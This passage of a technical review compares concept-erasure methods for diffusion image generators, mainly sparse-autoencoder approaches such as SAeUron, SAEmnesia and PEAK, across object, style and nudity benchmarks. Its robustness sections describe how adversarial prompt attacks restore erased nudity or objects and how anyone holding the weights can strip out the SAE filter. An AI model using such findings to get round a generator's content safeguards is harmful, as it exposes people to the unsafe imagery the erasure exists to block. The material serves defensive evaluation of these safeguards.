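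In the abstract of their SAEmnesia paper, Cassano and colleagues report a "9.22% improvement" on objects, with this rerun as the baseline. Against version 3 of SAeUron, the gain is about 1.6 points and no longer extends to every measure. SAEmnesia removes objects much more reliably (94.65% against 78.82%), but its IRA is four points lower and its CRA seven points lower.

If Cassano and colleagues ran both methods through the same code, the 9.22-point difference is still a fair estimate of what the labels added under those conditions, because any flaw in the code affected both methods. But the rerun can't show how far SAEmnesia is ahead of the best published SAeUron result. The same applies to patch replacement, which left SAeUron's average more than five points below version 3.

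The fine-tuning erasers' scores look much more stable because none of these papers measured them again. Cywiński and Deja took the scores from Zhang and colleagues, who built the benchmark, and the papers on SAEmnesia, SAEParate and patch replacement repeat the same figures to the second decimal place. If Zhang and colleagues chose poor settings for one eraser, all of these papers repeat the resulting score. By contrast, the people who tuned the SAE methods wanted them to do well, and chose settings separately for each object using validation prompts. SAeUron's SAE also learned from images of all the benchmark's objects and styles, whereas ESD needs only the name of the target. A fine-tuning eraser might score higher with equally careful tuning.

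### Removing several concepts

An operator of an image generator may receive removal requests one after another, for example from different artists. With a fine-tuning eraser, each new request usually means training a model that earlier requests have already altered. This can damage more of the remaining concepts or bring back a concept removed earlier. With SAeUron, a new request only adds features to the list.

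Cywiński and Deja used the benchmark's sequential test, which removes six styles one at a time in a fixed order: Abstractionism, Byzantine, Cartoon, Cold Warm, Ukiyoe and Van Gogh. After each step they measured UA over all the styles removed so far and averaged IRA and CRA into one retention score. The fine-tuning methods lost more and more of the other concepts, while SAeUron kept most of them. Cassano and colleagues report that SAeUron's UA stayed between 97.0% and 97.3% throughout, while SAEmnesia's rose from 96.8% after one style to 99.0% after six.

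Cywiński and Deja also tried removing 49 of the 50 styles at once. One feature per timestep is enough to remove a style, so this involves at most 49 of the SAE's 20,480 features at each timestep. The experiment is a severe test of removal, but it can test style retention only on the one remaining style.

Damage accumulates much more when objects are removed. Retention was poor after Cassano and colleagues removed nine of them. Kim and colleagues also saw SAeUron's retention collapse when they removed five objects in a row, but they report that SAEParate avoided this.

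The two cases differ because removing an object harms other concepts more than removing a style does, and the losses accumulate. SAeUron retains about 99.25% of other concepts after removing one style. If six removals each spoiled a separate 0.75% of the images, about 95.5% would remain intact. For objects, the version 3 scores imply retention of about 95.5% per removal, so nine independent removals would leave only about 66% intact. The real edits aren't independent, since they may tend to spoil the same images, but a small loss per object can still become serious after nine removals.

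### The feature that cats and dogs share

Removing one concept can degrade similar ones. Cywiński and Deja found that erasing either cats or dogs makes images of the other worse, and they traced this to an animal-head feature that their score selects for both concepts at the start of denoising.

To remove cats, SAeUron suppresses a single feature at each timestep, and in the first ten timesteps that feature is also needed to generate dogs. To remove dogs, it suppresses two features, with a multiplier of −20 instead of −15. This stronger suppression may be why removing dogs damaged cats more than removing cats damaged dogs. At later timesteps, the selected features are either inactive or much weaker on the other animal, so the method can separate the two once the image has taken shape.

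An operator could leave the first ten timesteps unedited to protect the other animal, but the later edit would then have to remove something already in the image. For the sample pictures in their paper, Cassano and colleagues applied SAEmnesia only during the last 25 steps, with a multiplier of −1, to reduce artifacts. In their benchmark tests, they applied it at every step.

Removing the overlap during training can also have drawbacks. In two of Cassano and colleagues' fine-tuned SAE variants, cats and dogs no longer shared a top feature at any timestep, but one variant badly damaged styles and the other often failed to remove the object.

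Fine-tuning erasers also damage classes similar to the one they remove. Cywiński and Deja note that Zhang and colleagues had already found this across the methods they tested. With an SAE, a person can at least see which feature is responsible, whereas with a fine-tuned model they can see only that, for example, cats got worse when dogs were removed.

### Removing one combination of style and object

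UnlearnCanvas scores the removal of a single combination, such as dogs in the Cartoon style, with UA and three retention measures. Style consistency covers other objects in the target style, object consistency covers the target object in other styles, and the last measure covers prompts that share neither. Kim and colleagues give these results, in per cent:

| Method | UA | Style consistency | Object consistency | Unrelated prompts | Average |
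|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91.42 | 4.88 | 14.72 | 84.38 | 48.85 |
| UCE | 75.97 | 4.53 | 5.72 | 35.42 | 30.41 |
| CA | 47.92 | 10.08 | 56.35 | 81.54 | 48.97 |
| SalUn | 42.21 | 62.45 | 70.93 | 87.28 | 65.72 |
| EDiff | 71.33 | 35.23 | 26.32 | 51.52 | 46.10 |
| SAeUron | 63.00 | 16.98 | 75.84 | 71.90 | 56.93 |
| SAEParate | 94.11 | 93.49 | 91.66 | 98.82 | 94.52 |

After erasure with ESD, the model has mostly lost both the style and the object. It still handles unrelated prompts well, so an evaluation without the table's two middle columns would make ESD look selective. With SAeUron, the model still generates most dogs in other styles but loses the Cartoon style for nearly all other objects. Nothing in unsupervised training specifically favors an SAE feature for "dog in the Cartoon style", and the features that score highest for the combination may just be Cartoon features.

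SalUn again has the best average among the erasers that don't use an SAE, but it fails to remove the target more than half the time. SAEParate scores far higher than every other method here, but its training focused on the combinations to be erased. Its result, like a fine-tuning eraser's, therefore depends on knowing the removal request in advance.

### Memory, storage and time

The published cost figures favour the SAE methods.

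| Method | Storage (GB) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 4.0 | 30.8 |
| EDiff | 4.0 | 27.8 |
| ESD | 4.3 | 17.8 |
| CA | 4.2 | 10.1 |
| UCE | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| SAEParate | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| SAeUron, SAEmnesia | 0.2 | 2.8 |

The storage gap grows with the number of separate erasures. A company that wanted to offer all 70 UnlearnCanvas removals individually would need about 300 GB of ESD models, one for each concept. SAeUron would need two SAEs, totaling about 0.4 GB, plus a list of features and settings.

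These figures don't include preparing an SAE's training data, which requires running the full generator on many prompts and storing the activations. ESD may well use fewer resources overall if an operator has only one concept to remove, while the SAE is more efficient for many requests.

Fine-tuned models run at their original speed, while an SAE adds a little computation to every timestep. Cassano and colleagues measured 3.55 seconds per image without an SAE, 3.64 with SAeUron and 3.62 with SAEmnesia. The difference between the two methods is probably noise, since they timed only ten images and both methods run an SAE of the same size, but they count it as a small advantage for SAEmnesia.

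### Nudity on I2P

The nudity results that Cassano and colleagues collected are for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The usual total counts armpits, feet and bellies as much as any other category, so the table also includes a narrower total, which sums only the published counts for female breasts, genitals and buttocks.

| Method | All detections | Breasts (female), genitals, buttocks | CLIPScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
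| None | 743 | 320 | 31.34 | 14.04 |
| CA | 838 | 372 | 31.37 | 16.25 |
| UCE | 182 | 51 | 30.85 | 14.07 |
| ESD-u | 123 | 34 | 30.21 | 15.10 |
| MACE | 111 | 25 | 29.41 | 13.42 |
| AdvUnlearn | 28 | 2 | 28.14 | 17.18 |
| SAeUron | 18 | 8 | 30.89 | 14.37 |
| SAEmnesia, two features | 9 | 5 | 30.98 | 14.72 |

(For AdvUnlearn and MACE, the published categories add up to 23 and 109, slightly less than the published totals.)

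SAeUron removes more nudity than every fine-tuning eraser in the table by the usual total, but AdvUnlearn is ahead by the narrower count because nearly all its remaining detections are armpits and feet. Both methods leave very few detections across 4,703 images, so their order could easily change with different random seeds. CA produced more nudity than the unedited model by both counts.

SAeUron and AdvUnlearn differ more in how they affect ordinary images. On COCO captions, CLIPScore falls by 0.45 with SAeUron and by 3.20 with AdvUnlearn, so AdvUnlearn's images match their captions much less well. ESD-u loses 1.13 and still leaves several times as many detections as SAeUron. These results are the best evidence that SAE features can remove unsafe content with little damage to other images. AdvUnlearn also does worse on FID, but FID is not a reliable measure of damage here, since MACE has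 a lower FID than the unedited model and a clearly worse CLIPScore.

Suppression often damages the images that would have contained nudity. None of these columns measures this damage, which may itself lower the count.

Counts from different papers are not comparable either, because the total for the unedited model varies. He and colleagues report a best result of 17 detections for the text-encoder method SNCE, down from 646, while SAeUron's count is 18, down from 743. SNCE therefore has the lower count but leaves a slightly larger share of the original detections, 2.6% compared with 2.4%. Even this correction is rough, because whatever changed the starting total may not have affected every method in the same proportion.

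### Hate, violence and other abstract categories

I2P also contains prompts for broader kinds of harmful content. Cywiński and Deja used Q16, an automatic detector of inappropriate images, to test SAeUron on six categories. The table gives the share of images that Q16 flagged.

| Category | Unedited model | SAeUron | ESD-x | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 44.2% | 45.4% | 26.8% | 36.4% |
| Harassment | 37.5% | 40.7% | 24.0% | 29.5% |
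| Violence | 46.3% | 46.9% | 35.1% | 34.1% |
| Self-harm | 47.9% | 41.6% | 33.7% | 30.8% |
| Shocking content | 59.5% | 53.9% | 40.1% | 41.1% |
| Illegal activity | 40.0% | 36.3% | 26.7% | 29.0% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 44.6% | 31.1% | 33.5% |

SAeUron hardly changes the overall flagged share and slightly raises it for hate, harassment and violence. It still alters other images, lowering CLIPScore on ordinary captions from 31.34 to 30.45. This drop is larger than with ESD-x, which removes far more of the unwanted content.

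Cywiński and Deja's explanation is that their SAE's features represent visible things. Nudity and blood are visible, but hate has no fixed appearance. A hateful image might show a crowd, a symbol or a person's expression, all of which also appear in harmless pictures, so few features score highly as specific to hate.

The results for ESD-x and UCE fit this explanation, because both methods define the concept by its name. A word such as "violence" can influence many kinds of picture through cross-attention, so changing how the model responds to the word can affect all of them at once. Still, ESD-x left almost a third of the images inappropriate, so a name covers these categories only partly. The text-encoder SAEs also work on the prompt's words and may suit abstract concepts better than SAeUron does, although SNCE's partial success against violence relied on blood, a visible sign of it.

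## Robustness compared with fine-tuning erasers

The results in the previous section come from prompts that nobody had tuned against the eraser. UnlearnDiffAtk tunes its prompts to each edited model. SAeUron resists this attack better than any fine-tuning eraser in the published comparison when the concept is nudity, but for objects the attack reverses more than half of its removals, at least as measured by the classifier. Anyone who has the generator's weights can also bypass SAeUron without an adversarial prompt, by running the generator without the SAE. Two groups have responded by using SAE features to guide fine-tuning, which puts the removal in the generator's own weights instead of a separate module that can be switched off.

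### Nudity

Cywiński and Deja used the 143 nudity prompts supplied with UnlearnDiffAtk, all of which make the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce nudity. The table gives the percentage of prompts that still produced nudity after erasure, first as written and then after the attack tuned them.

| Method | Prompts as written | Under UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 21.83 | 79.58 |
| ESD | 20.42 | 76.05 |
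| RECE | 13.38 | 75.42 |
| MACE | 9.10 | 74.57 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.75 | 21.13 |
| SalUn | 1.41 | 11.27 |
| Scissorhands | 0.00 | 7.04 |
| EraseDiff | 0.00 | 2.11 |
| SAeUron | 0.00 | 1.40 |

Results on ordinary prompts are a poor guide to robustness. MACE blocked nudity for 91% of the prompts as written, but the attack brought it back for three quarters of them. AdvUnlearn trains against adversarial prompts and, as expected, did much better. SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff did better still without that training.

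SAeUron leads EraseDiff by a single prompt. Its 1.40% is two successful attacks out of 143, and EraseDiff's 2.11% works out to three out of 142.

An eraser can also get a low attack rate by ruining images, and the table has no measure of image quality. EraseDiff and Scissorhands damaged many other images when they removed objects on UnlearnCanvas, so some of their robustness to the nudity attack may come from similar damage.

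The same doubt applies to SAeUron, because strong suppression often corrupts the images that would have contained nudity. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran SAeUron on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that it removed nudity from every test image. But its FID was 310.46, compared with 102.07 for ESD, which suggests that their version of SAeUron badly damaged the model's output.

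There is also reason to expect real robustness from an edit inside the denoiser. An adversarial prompt may look nothing like a request for nudity, so a method that inspects the text can miss it. But the prompt succeeds only if it makes the denoiser generate bare skin, which should activate SAeUron's nudity features regardless of the wording.

### Objects

Cywiński and Deja found that the attack hardly affected the removal of styles on UnlearnCanvas but greatly reduced unlearning accuracy (UA) for objects. Cassano and colleagues' SAEmnesia paper gives figures for both SAE methods, and their *Look But Don't Touch* adds patch replacement, with the mask widened by one patch. The last column of the table is the fall in UA divided by the UA before the attack.

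| Method | UA before attack | UA after attack | Share of removals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, suppression | 83.7% | 34.2% | 59% |
| SAeUron, patch replacement | 84.6% | 28.3% | 67% |
| SAEmnesia, suppression | 97.6% | 57.5% | 41% |
| SAEmnesia, patch replacement | 91.1% | 56.2% | 38% |

Patch replacement doesn't solve the problem and leaves SAeUron somewhat more vulnerable. Cassano and colleagues count it as an improvement for SAEmnesia because the attack lowers UA by 34.9 points instead of 40.1, but UA is lower before the attack and slightly lower after it. Widening the mask by two patches gives similar results, with UA after the attack at 28.8% for SAeUron and 54.6% for SAEmnesia.

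The table contains only SAE methods, so it can't show whether fine-tuning erasers would protect objects any better.

The two groups also explain robustness in opposite ways. Cywiński and Deja attribute SAeUron's robustness to its SAE learning without supervision. Cassano and colleagues suspect that SAEmnesia is more robust because supervision ties each concept more closely to its feature. Neither group tests its explanation separately.

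### Does the object really come back?

Cywiński and Deja dispute that the attack restores the objects. They again point out that the classifier must still assign a label once the object is gone. UnlearnDiffAtk checks the predicted label in every round and counts a success when it matches the erased object, even if the match is due to chance.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. With a one-in-20 chance per guess, the chance of at least one hit in the attack's 40 rounds, if the guesses were independent, would be

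$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$$

so guessing alone could reverse 87% of removals, more than the attack achieved against any of these methods. The checks aren't really independent, because successive rounds produce similar images. But it would take only about 17 independent guesses to reach SAeUron's 59%, and about ten to reach SAEmnesia's 41%.

The result for styles fits this explanation. A picture without its Van Gogh style still has some other look, which probably gives the classifier a more stable alternative than an empty scene does.

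As further evidence, Cywiński and Deja measured the CLIPScore between each image and the name of the erased object. It was 0.2329 before the attack and 0.2403 after a successful one. Their sample images show no buildings, flames, trees or statues after attacks that the classifier counted as successes.

The small rise in CLIPScore is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report the score for images that contain the object. If such images scored 0.28, the average would have moved about 16% of the way from the score for images without the object to the score for images with it, which could mean that roughly one success in six was real. If they scored 0.25, the share would be over 40%.

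Several tests could settle the question:

- People, or a separate object detector, could check every image that the classifier counts as a success.
- The classifier could have an extra label for images with no recognisable object.
- A control run could use the same number of rounds with arbitrary text in place of the tuned text. If it "succeeded" about as often, the classifier's guesses would explain the result.
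- Researchers could report the attack rate for each object. If guessing is the cause, attacks should succeed often for "Sea" and "Trees", the classifier's usual labels for images without a clear object, and seldom for bears or sandwiches.

Until someone runs such a test, 34.2% and 57.5% are best read as lower limits on how many removals survive this attack. The ranking of the two methods is also uncertain, since SAEmnesia's higher score may partly reflect how the classifier labels its damaged images.

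### Were the attacks adapted to the SAE?

UnlearnDiffAtk attacks each edited model separately, but it was designed for models with changed weights. All three papers describe the same standard settings, and their descriptions don't mention adapting the attack to the SAE.

SAeUron's TopK rule and activation threshold switch features on and off abruptly, so the standard attack may get little useful feedback, as with ItD's classifier. The 1.40% result for nudity therefore shows only that SAeUron resists the standard attack over a fixed number of rounds. It is unknown how well it would resist an attacker who had studied the method or had many more rounds.

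Ring-A-Bell is a black-box attack, so it needs no access to the edited model's internals. In the SAEmnesia paper, it reduced object UA only from 82.0% to 79.5% for SAeUron and from 97.5% to 97.0% for SAEmnesia. The drops could be small because the attack is weaker. The guessing explanation would also account for them if each prompt gives the classifier fewer chances to be wrong.

Xiahou and colleagues provide an outside comparison on SDXL Turbo with four timesteps. They used UnlearnDiffAtk prompts, which they note transfer poorly between generators. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. ConceptPrune removes neurons associated with the concept, and ConceptACP is Xiahou and colleagues' own method.

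| Method | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 36.61 | 14.14 | 44.32 | 29.17 |
| ESD | 30.83 | 26.34 | 45.45 | 22.50 |
| UCE | 30.44 | 7.87 | 27.27 | 5.83 |
| ConceptPrune | 1.35 | 3.53 | 15.91 | 12.50 |
| SAeUron | 18.11 | 12.54 | 35.23 | 34.17 |
| ConceptACP | 5.97 | 7.98 | 15.91 | 21.67 |

SAeUron looks much weaker here than in its developers' tests, and UCE beats it on everything except nudity. But the prompts are a mild test, since even the unedited model shows nudity only about a third of the time. SAeUron also worked badly on this generator without any attack. With ordinary prompts and four timesteps, a classifier judged nudity absent in only 24.8% of SAeUron's images and parachutes absent in 17.6%. The table therefore mostly measures incomplete erasure, though it suggests that SAeUron's robustness on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not carry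 over to other generators without retuning.

### Anyone with the weights can remove the SAE

Cywiński and Deja concede that SAeUron is practical only where users have no direct access to the model, because users of an open-source release could easily remove the blocking mechanism. Cassano and colleagues mention this removability as an advantage of SAEmnesia, since detaching the SAE restores the original model exactly. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, list it as a drawback of SAE erasers and instead edit the cross-attention weights directly.

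Which attack results matter in practice depends on what the attacker can access. If a company keeps the generator on its own servers, users can send prompts and see images but can't inspect the model, so black-box results such as those for Ring-A-Bell are the more realistic guide. If the weights and the SAE are both public, an attacker hardly needs UnlearnDiffAtk, because the unprotected generator is already available.

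A fine-tuned model has no separate part to remove, but this protects the model only if its original weights have never been released. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 are public, so people can still use them instead of an edited copy. Xiahou and colleagues aim only to prevent easy ways around an eraser, such as removing an added module, and say that a model's provider isn't responsible for what others do to the weights after release.

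### Using SAE features to guide fine-tuning

PEAK (Jiang et al., August 2026) uses an SAE to decide what fine-tuning should change, then discards the SAE. This SAE takes its input from the same blocks as SAeUron's but has only 1,280 features, equal to the number of activation dimensions.

To find the features for nudity, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 100 matched pairs of prompts, such as "A photo of a naked woman, hyperrealistic 8k" and the same text without "naked". For each half of the pairs they compute a score for every feature $f$:

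$$S_f = \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} Z_{t,f}\right)\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[f \in \text{top}_t]\right)$$

Here $Z_{t,f}$ is the feature's average activation at timestep $t$, and $\text{top}_t$ is a short list of the most active features at that timestep. The first factor measures how strongly the feature activates, and the second measures how often it is on the list. A feature with an average activation of 0.5 that is on the list at 40 of 50 timesteps scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A feature with an average of 0.8 that is on the list at only 10 timesteps scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

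PEAK selects a feature if its score is above a high percentile on the prompts with nudity but not above the same percentile on the matched prompts. A feature for faces is likely to score highly on both sets, so PEAK would not select it. The pairs are imperfect, because one prompt describes "a nude woman in a white dress" and several matched prompts add clothes instead of only removing the nudity.

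Seven features remain for nudity. Jiang and colleagues then train a copy of the denoiser and compare it with the frozen original on the same noisy latents. If $F$ is the set of selected features, and $z_f$ and $z^*_f$ are a feature's activations in the trained copy and the original, the losses are

$$L_{\text{erase}} = \operatorname{mean}_{f\in F}\; z_f^2$$
$$L_{\text{pres}} = \operatorname{mean}_{f\notin F}\,(z_f - z_f^*)^2$$
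$$L = L_{\text{erase}} + \lambda L_{\text{pres}}$$

The means also run over all patches and images in a batch. The first loss pushes the nudity features towards zero, and the second penalizes changes in every other feature. If a nudity feature falls from 0.8 to 0.2, its squared activation in the first loss falls from 0.64 to 0.04. If a feature for grass drifts from 0.5 to 0.4, its squared change in the second loss is 0.01.

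Training takes only 100 steps and changes only the cross-attention weights. The finished generator runs without the SAE, so it avoids the time the SAE adds to generation, which Xiahou and colleagues measured at 73.3% for SAeUron on the fast SDXL Turbo.

PEAK aims for feature activations of zero, whereas SAeUron needed strongly negative multipliers for objects. Zero may be enough for PEAK partly because its losses train the cross-attention layers leading up to the chosen block, which can then learn to stop supplying the concept. Plain ablation also seems to work well for nudity. When Jiang and colleagues set six features to zero during generation, without any fine-tuning, NudeNet's detections fell from 283 to two for breasts, from 132 to one for bellies and from 115 to four for armpits.

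Their ablations show how much each part contributes. Detections are counts on I2P, and the MMA-Diffusion column gives successes out of 1,000 adversarial prompts.

| Version of PEAK | Detections on I2P | MMA-Diffusion successes | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 582 | 965 | 26.63 |
| Seven random features | 619 | 470 | 26.48 |
| Features chosen by strength only | 8 | 16 | 26.53 |
| Features chosen by frequency only | 9 | 4 | 26.18 |
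| Strength times frequency | 6 | 8 | 26.46 |
| Same features, no preservation loss | 0 | 0 | 16.64 |

The choice of features matters, since fine-tuning on random ones removed none of the nudity on I2P. But random features halved the number of successful MMA-Diffusion attacks, so part of the gain on that test comes simply from disturbing the model. Multiplying strength by frequency is only slightly better than using either alone.

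In the last row, PEAK without the preservation loss has a perfect score on both safety tests, but its images no longer match their prompts. A low attack rate, in this table or any other, doesn't show that a model still produces the images it is prompted for.

### PEAK beside other robust erasers

Jiang and colleagues compare PEAK with erasers designed to resist attacks. Besides AdvUnlearn, these include STEREO, a two-stage method that Srivatsan and colleagues published in 2025, and ReCARE, a 2026 method meant to preserve other concepts. The three attack columns give success rates in per cent. Jiang and colleagues report the means for the unedited model and PEAK, and the other means are calculated from the figures in the table.

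| Method | Detections on I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Mean attack success | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 582 | 94.74 | 96.50 | 98.31 | 96.52 | 26.63 |
| ESD | 70 | 40.70 | 6.70 | 83.05 | 43.48 | 25.64 |
| MACE | 97 | 1.75 | 1.40 | 73.73 | 25.63 | 24.04 |
| ReCARE | 7 | 2.46 | 3.00 | 41.53 | 15.66 | 25.53 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 16.95 | 5.98 | 23.96 |
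| STEREO | 6 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 15.25 | 5.92 | 25.16 |
| PEAK | 6 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 16.10 | 5.63 | 26.46 |

(STEREO's three Ring-A-Bell results average 1.75%, not the printed 1.40%, which would raise its mean to 6.03%.)

PEAK, STEREO and AdvUnlearn are about equally robust. The UnlearnDiffAtk percentages are consistent with a set of 118 prompts, which would mean the attack succeeded 18 times against STEREO, 19 against PEAK and 20 against AdvUnlearn. PEAK damages the model less, however. Its CLIPScore is only 0.17 below the unedited model's, compared with drops of 1.47 for STEREO and 2.67 for AdvUnlearn. Its FID on 1,000 COCO captions is also the lowest of all the methods tested, at 41.59 compared with 54.24 for STEREO.

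The I2P result may slightly favour PEAK. Jiang and colleagues say they trained the SAE on a separate part of I2P, but they also report testing on 4,703 prompts, the whole collection.

PEAK's 16.10% under UnlearnDiffAtk is much higher than SAeUron's published 1.40%, but the two tests differ. ESD scores 83.05% in one and 76.05% in the other, and RECE scores 58.47% and 75.42%, respectively. Jiang and colleagues include no SAE-based eraser in their comparison. So there is no evidence that moving an SAE edit into the weights makes it harder to defeat with a prompt, though it does make the edit harder to remove.

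Jiang and colleagues say that text-encoder methods only break the link between words and a concept. This criticism could also apply to PEAK, which trains the cross-attention weights, where the text influences the image. When they trained the other layers or the whole U-Net instead, more nudity remained, with 18 and 14 detections on I2P, respectively.

The attacks also covered only nudity, where SAeUron was already strong. For the cartoon dog Snoopy and the Van Gogh style, Jiang and colleagues report results only for ordinary prompts. PEAK reduced recognition of Snoopy from 94.75% to zero and kept 94.84% recognition of other characters, but UCE did almost as well, at 0.38% and 95.13%. For Van Gogh, PEAK reduced recognition to 13.67% and preserved other styles better than UCE, at 81.58% compared with 73.25%. No one has yet tested whether fine-tuning with SAE features would prevent the large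 drop that SAeUron and SAEmnesia showed for objects.

ConceptACP (Xiahou and colleagues, October 2026) applies a negative multiplier to the selected SAE features and records the resulting output of a cross-attention block. It then fine-tunes that one block to produce the edited output for prompts with the concept and its original output for other prompts. Unlike PEAK, ConceptACP explicitly trains the model to leave unrelated prompts alone, but it also trains the effects of strong suppression into the weights. The model sometimes leaves out the whole person when asked for a nude, and for Van Gogh, strong settings can change the subject of the picture.

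On SDXL Turbo at four timesteps, ConceptACP removed concepts with an average success rate of 69.12%, compared with 22.86% for SAeUron. When attacks targeted nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk prompts succeeded less often against ConceptACP than against SAeUron, but MMA-Diffusion prompts succeeded more often, with rates of 16.60% for ConceptACP and 11.50% for SAeUron. ConceptPrune, which uses no SAE, was more robust than both on nudity, though Xiahou and colleagues found that it disturbed more of the features for unrelated concepts.

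Changing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that it has lost the concept either. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that several weight-edited models still respond to concept directions taken from the original model, mostly for objects and nudity.
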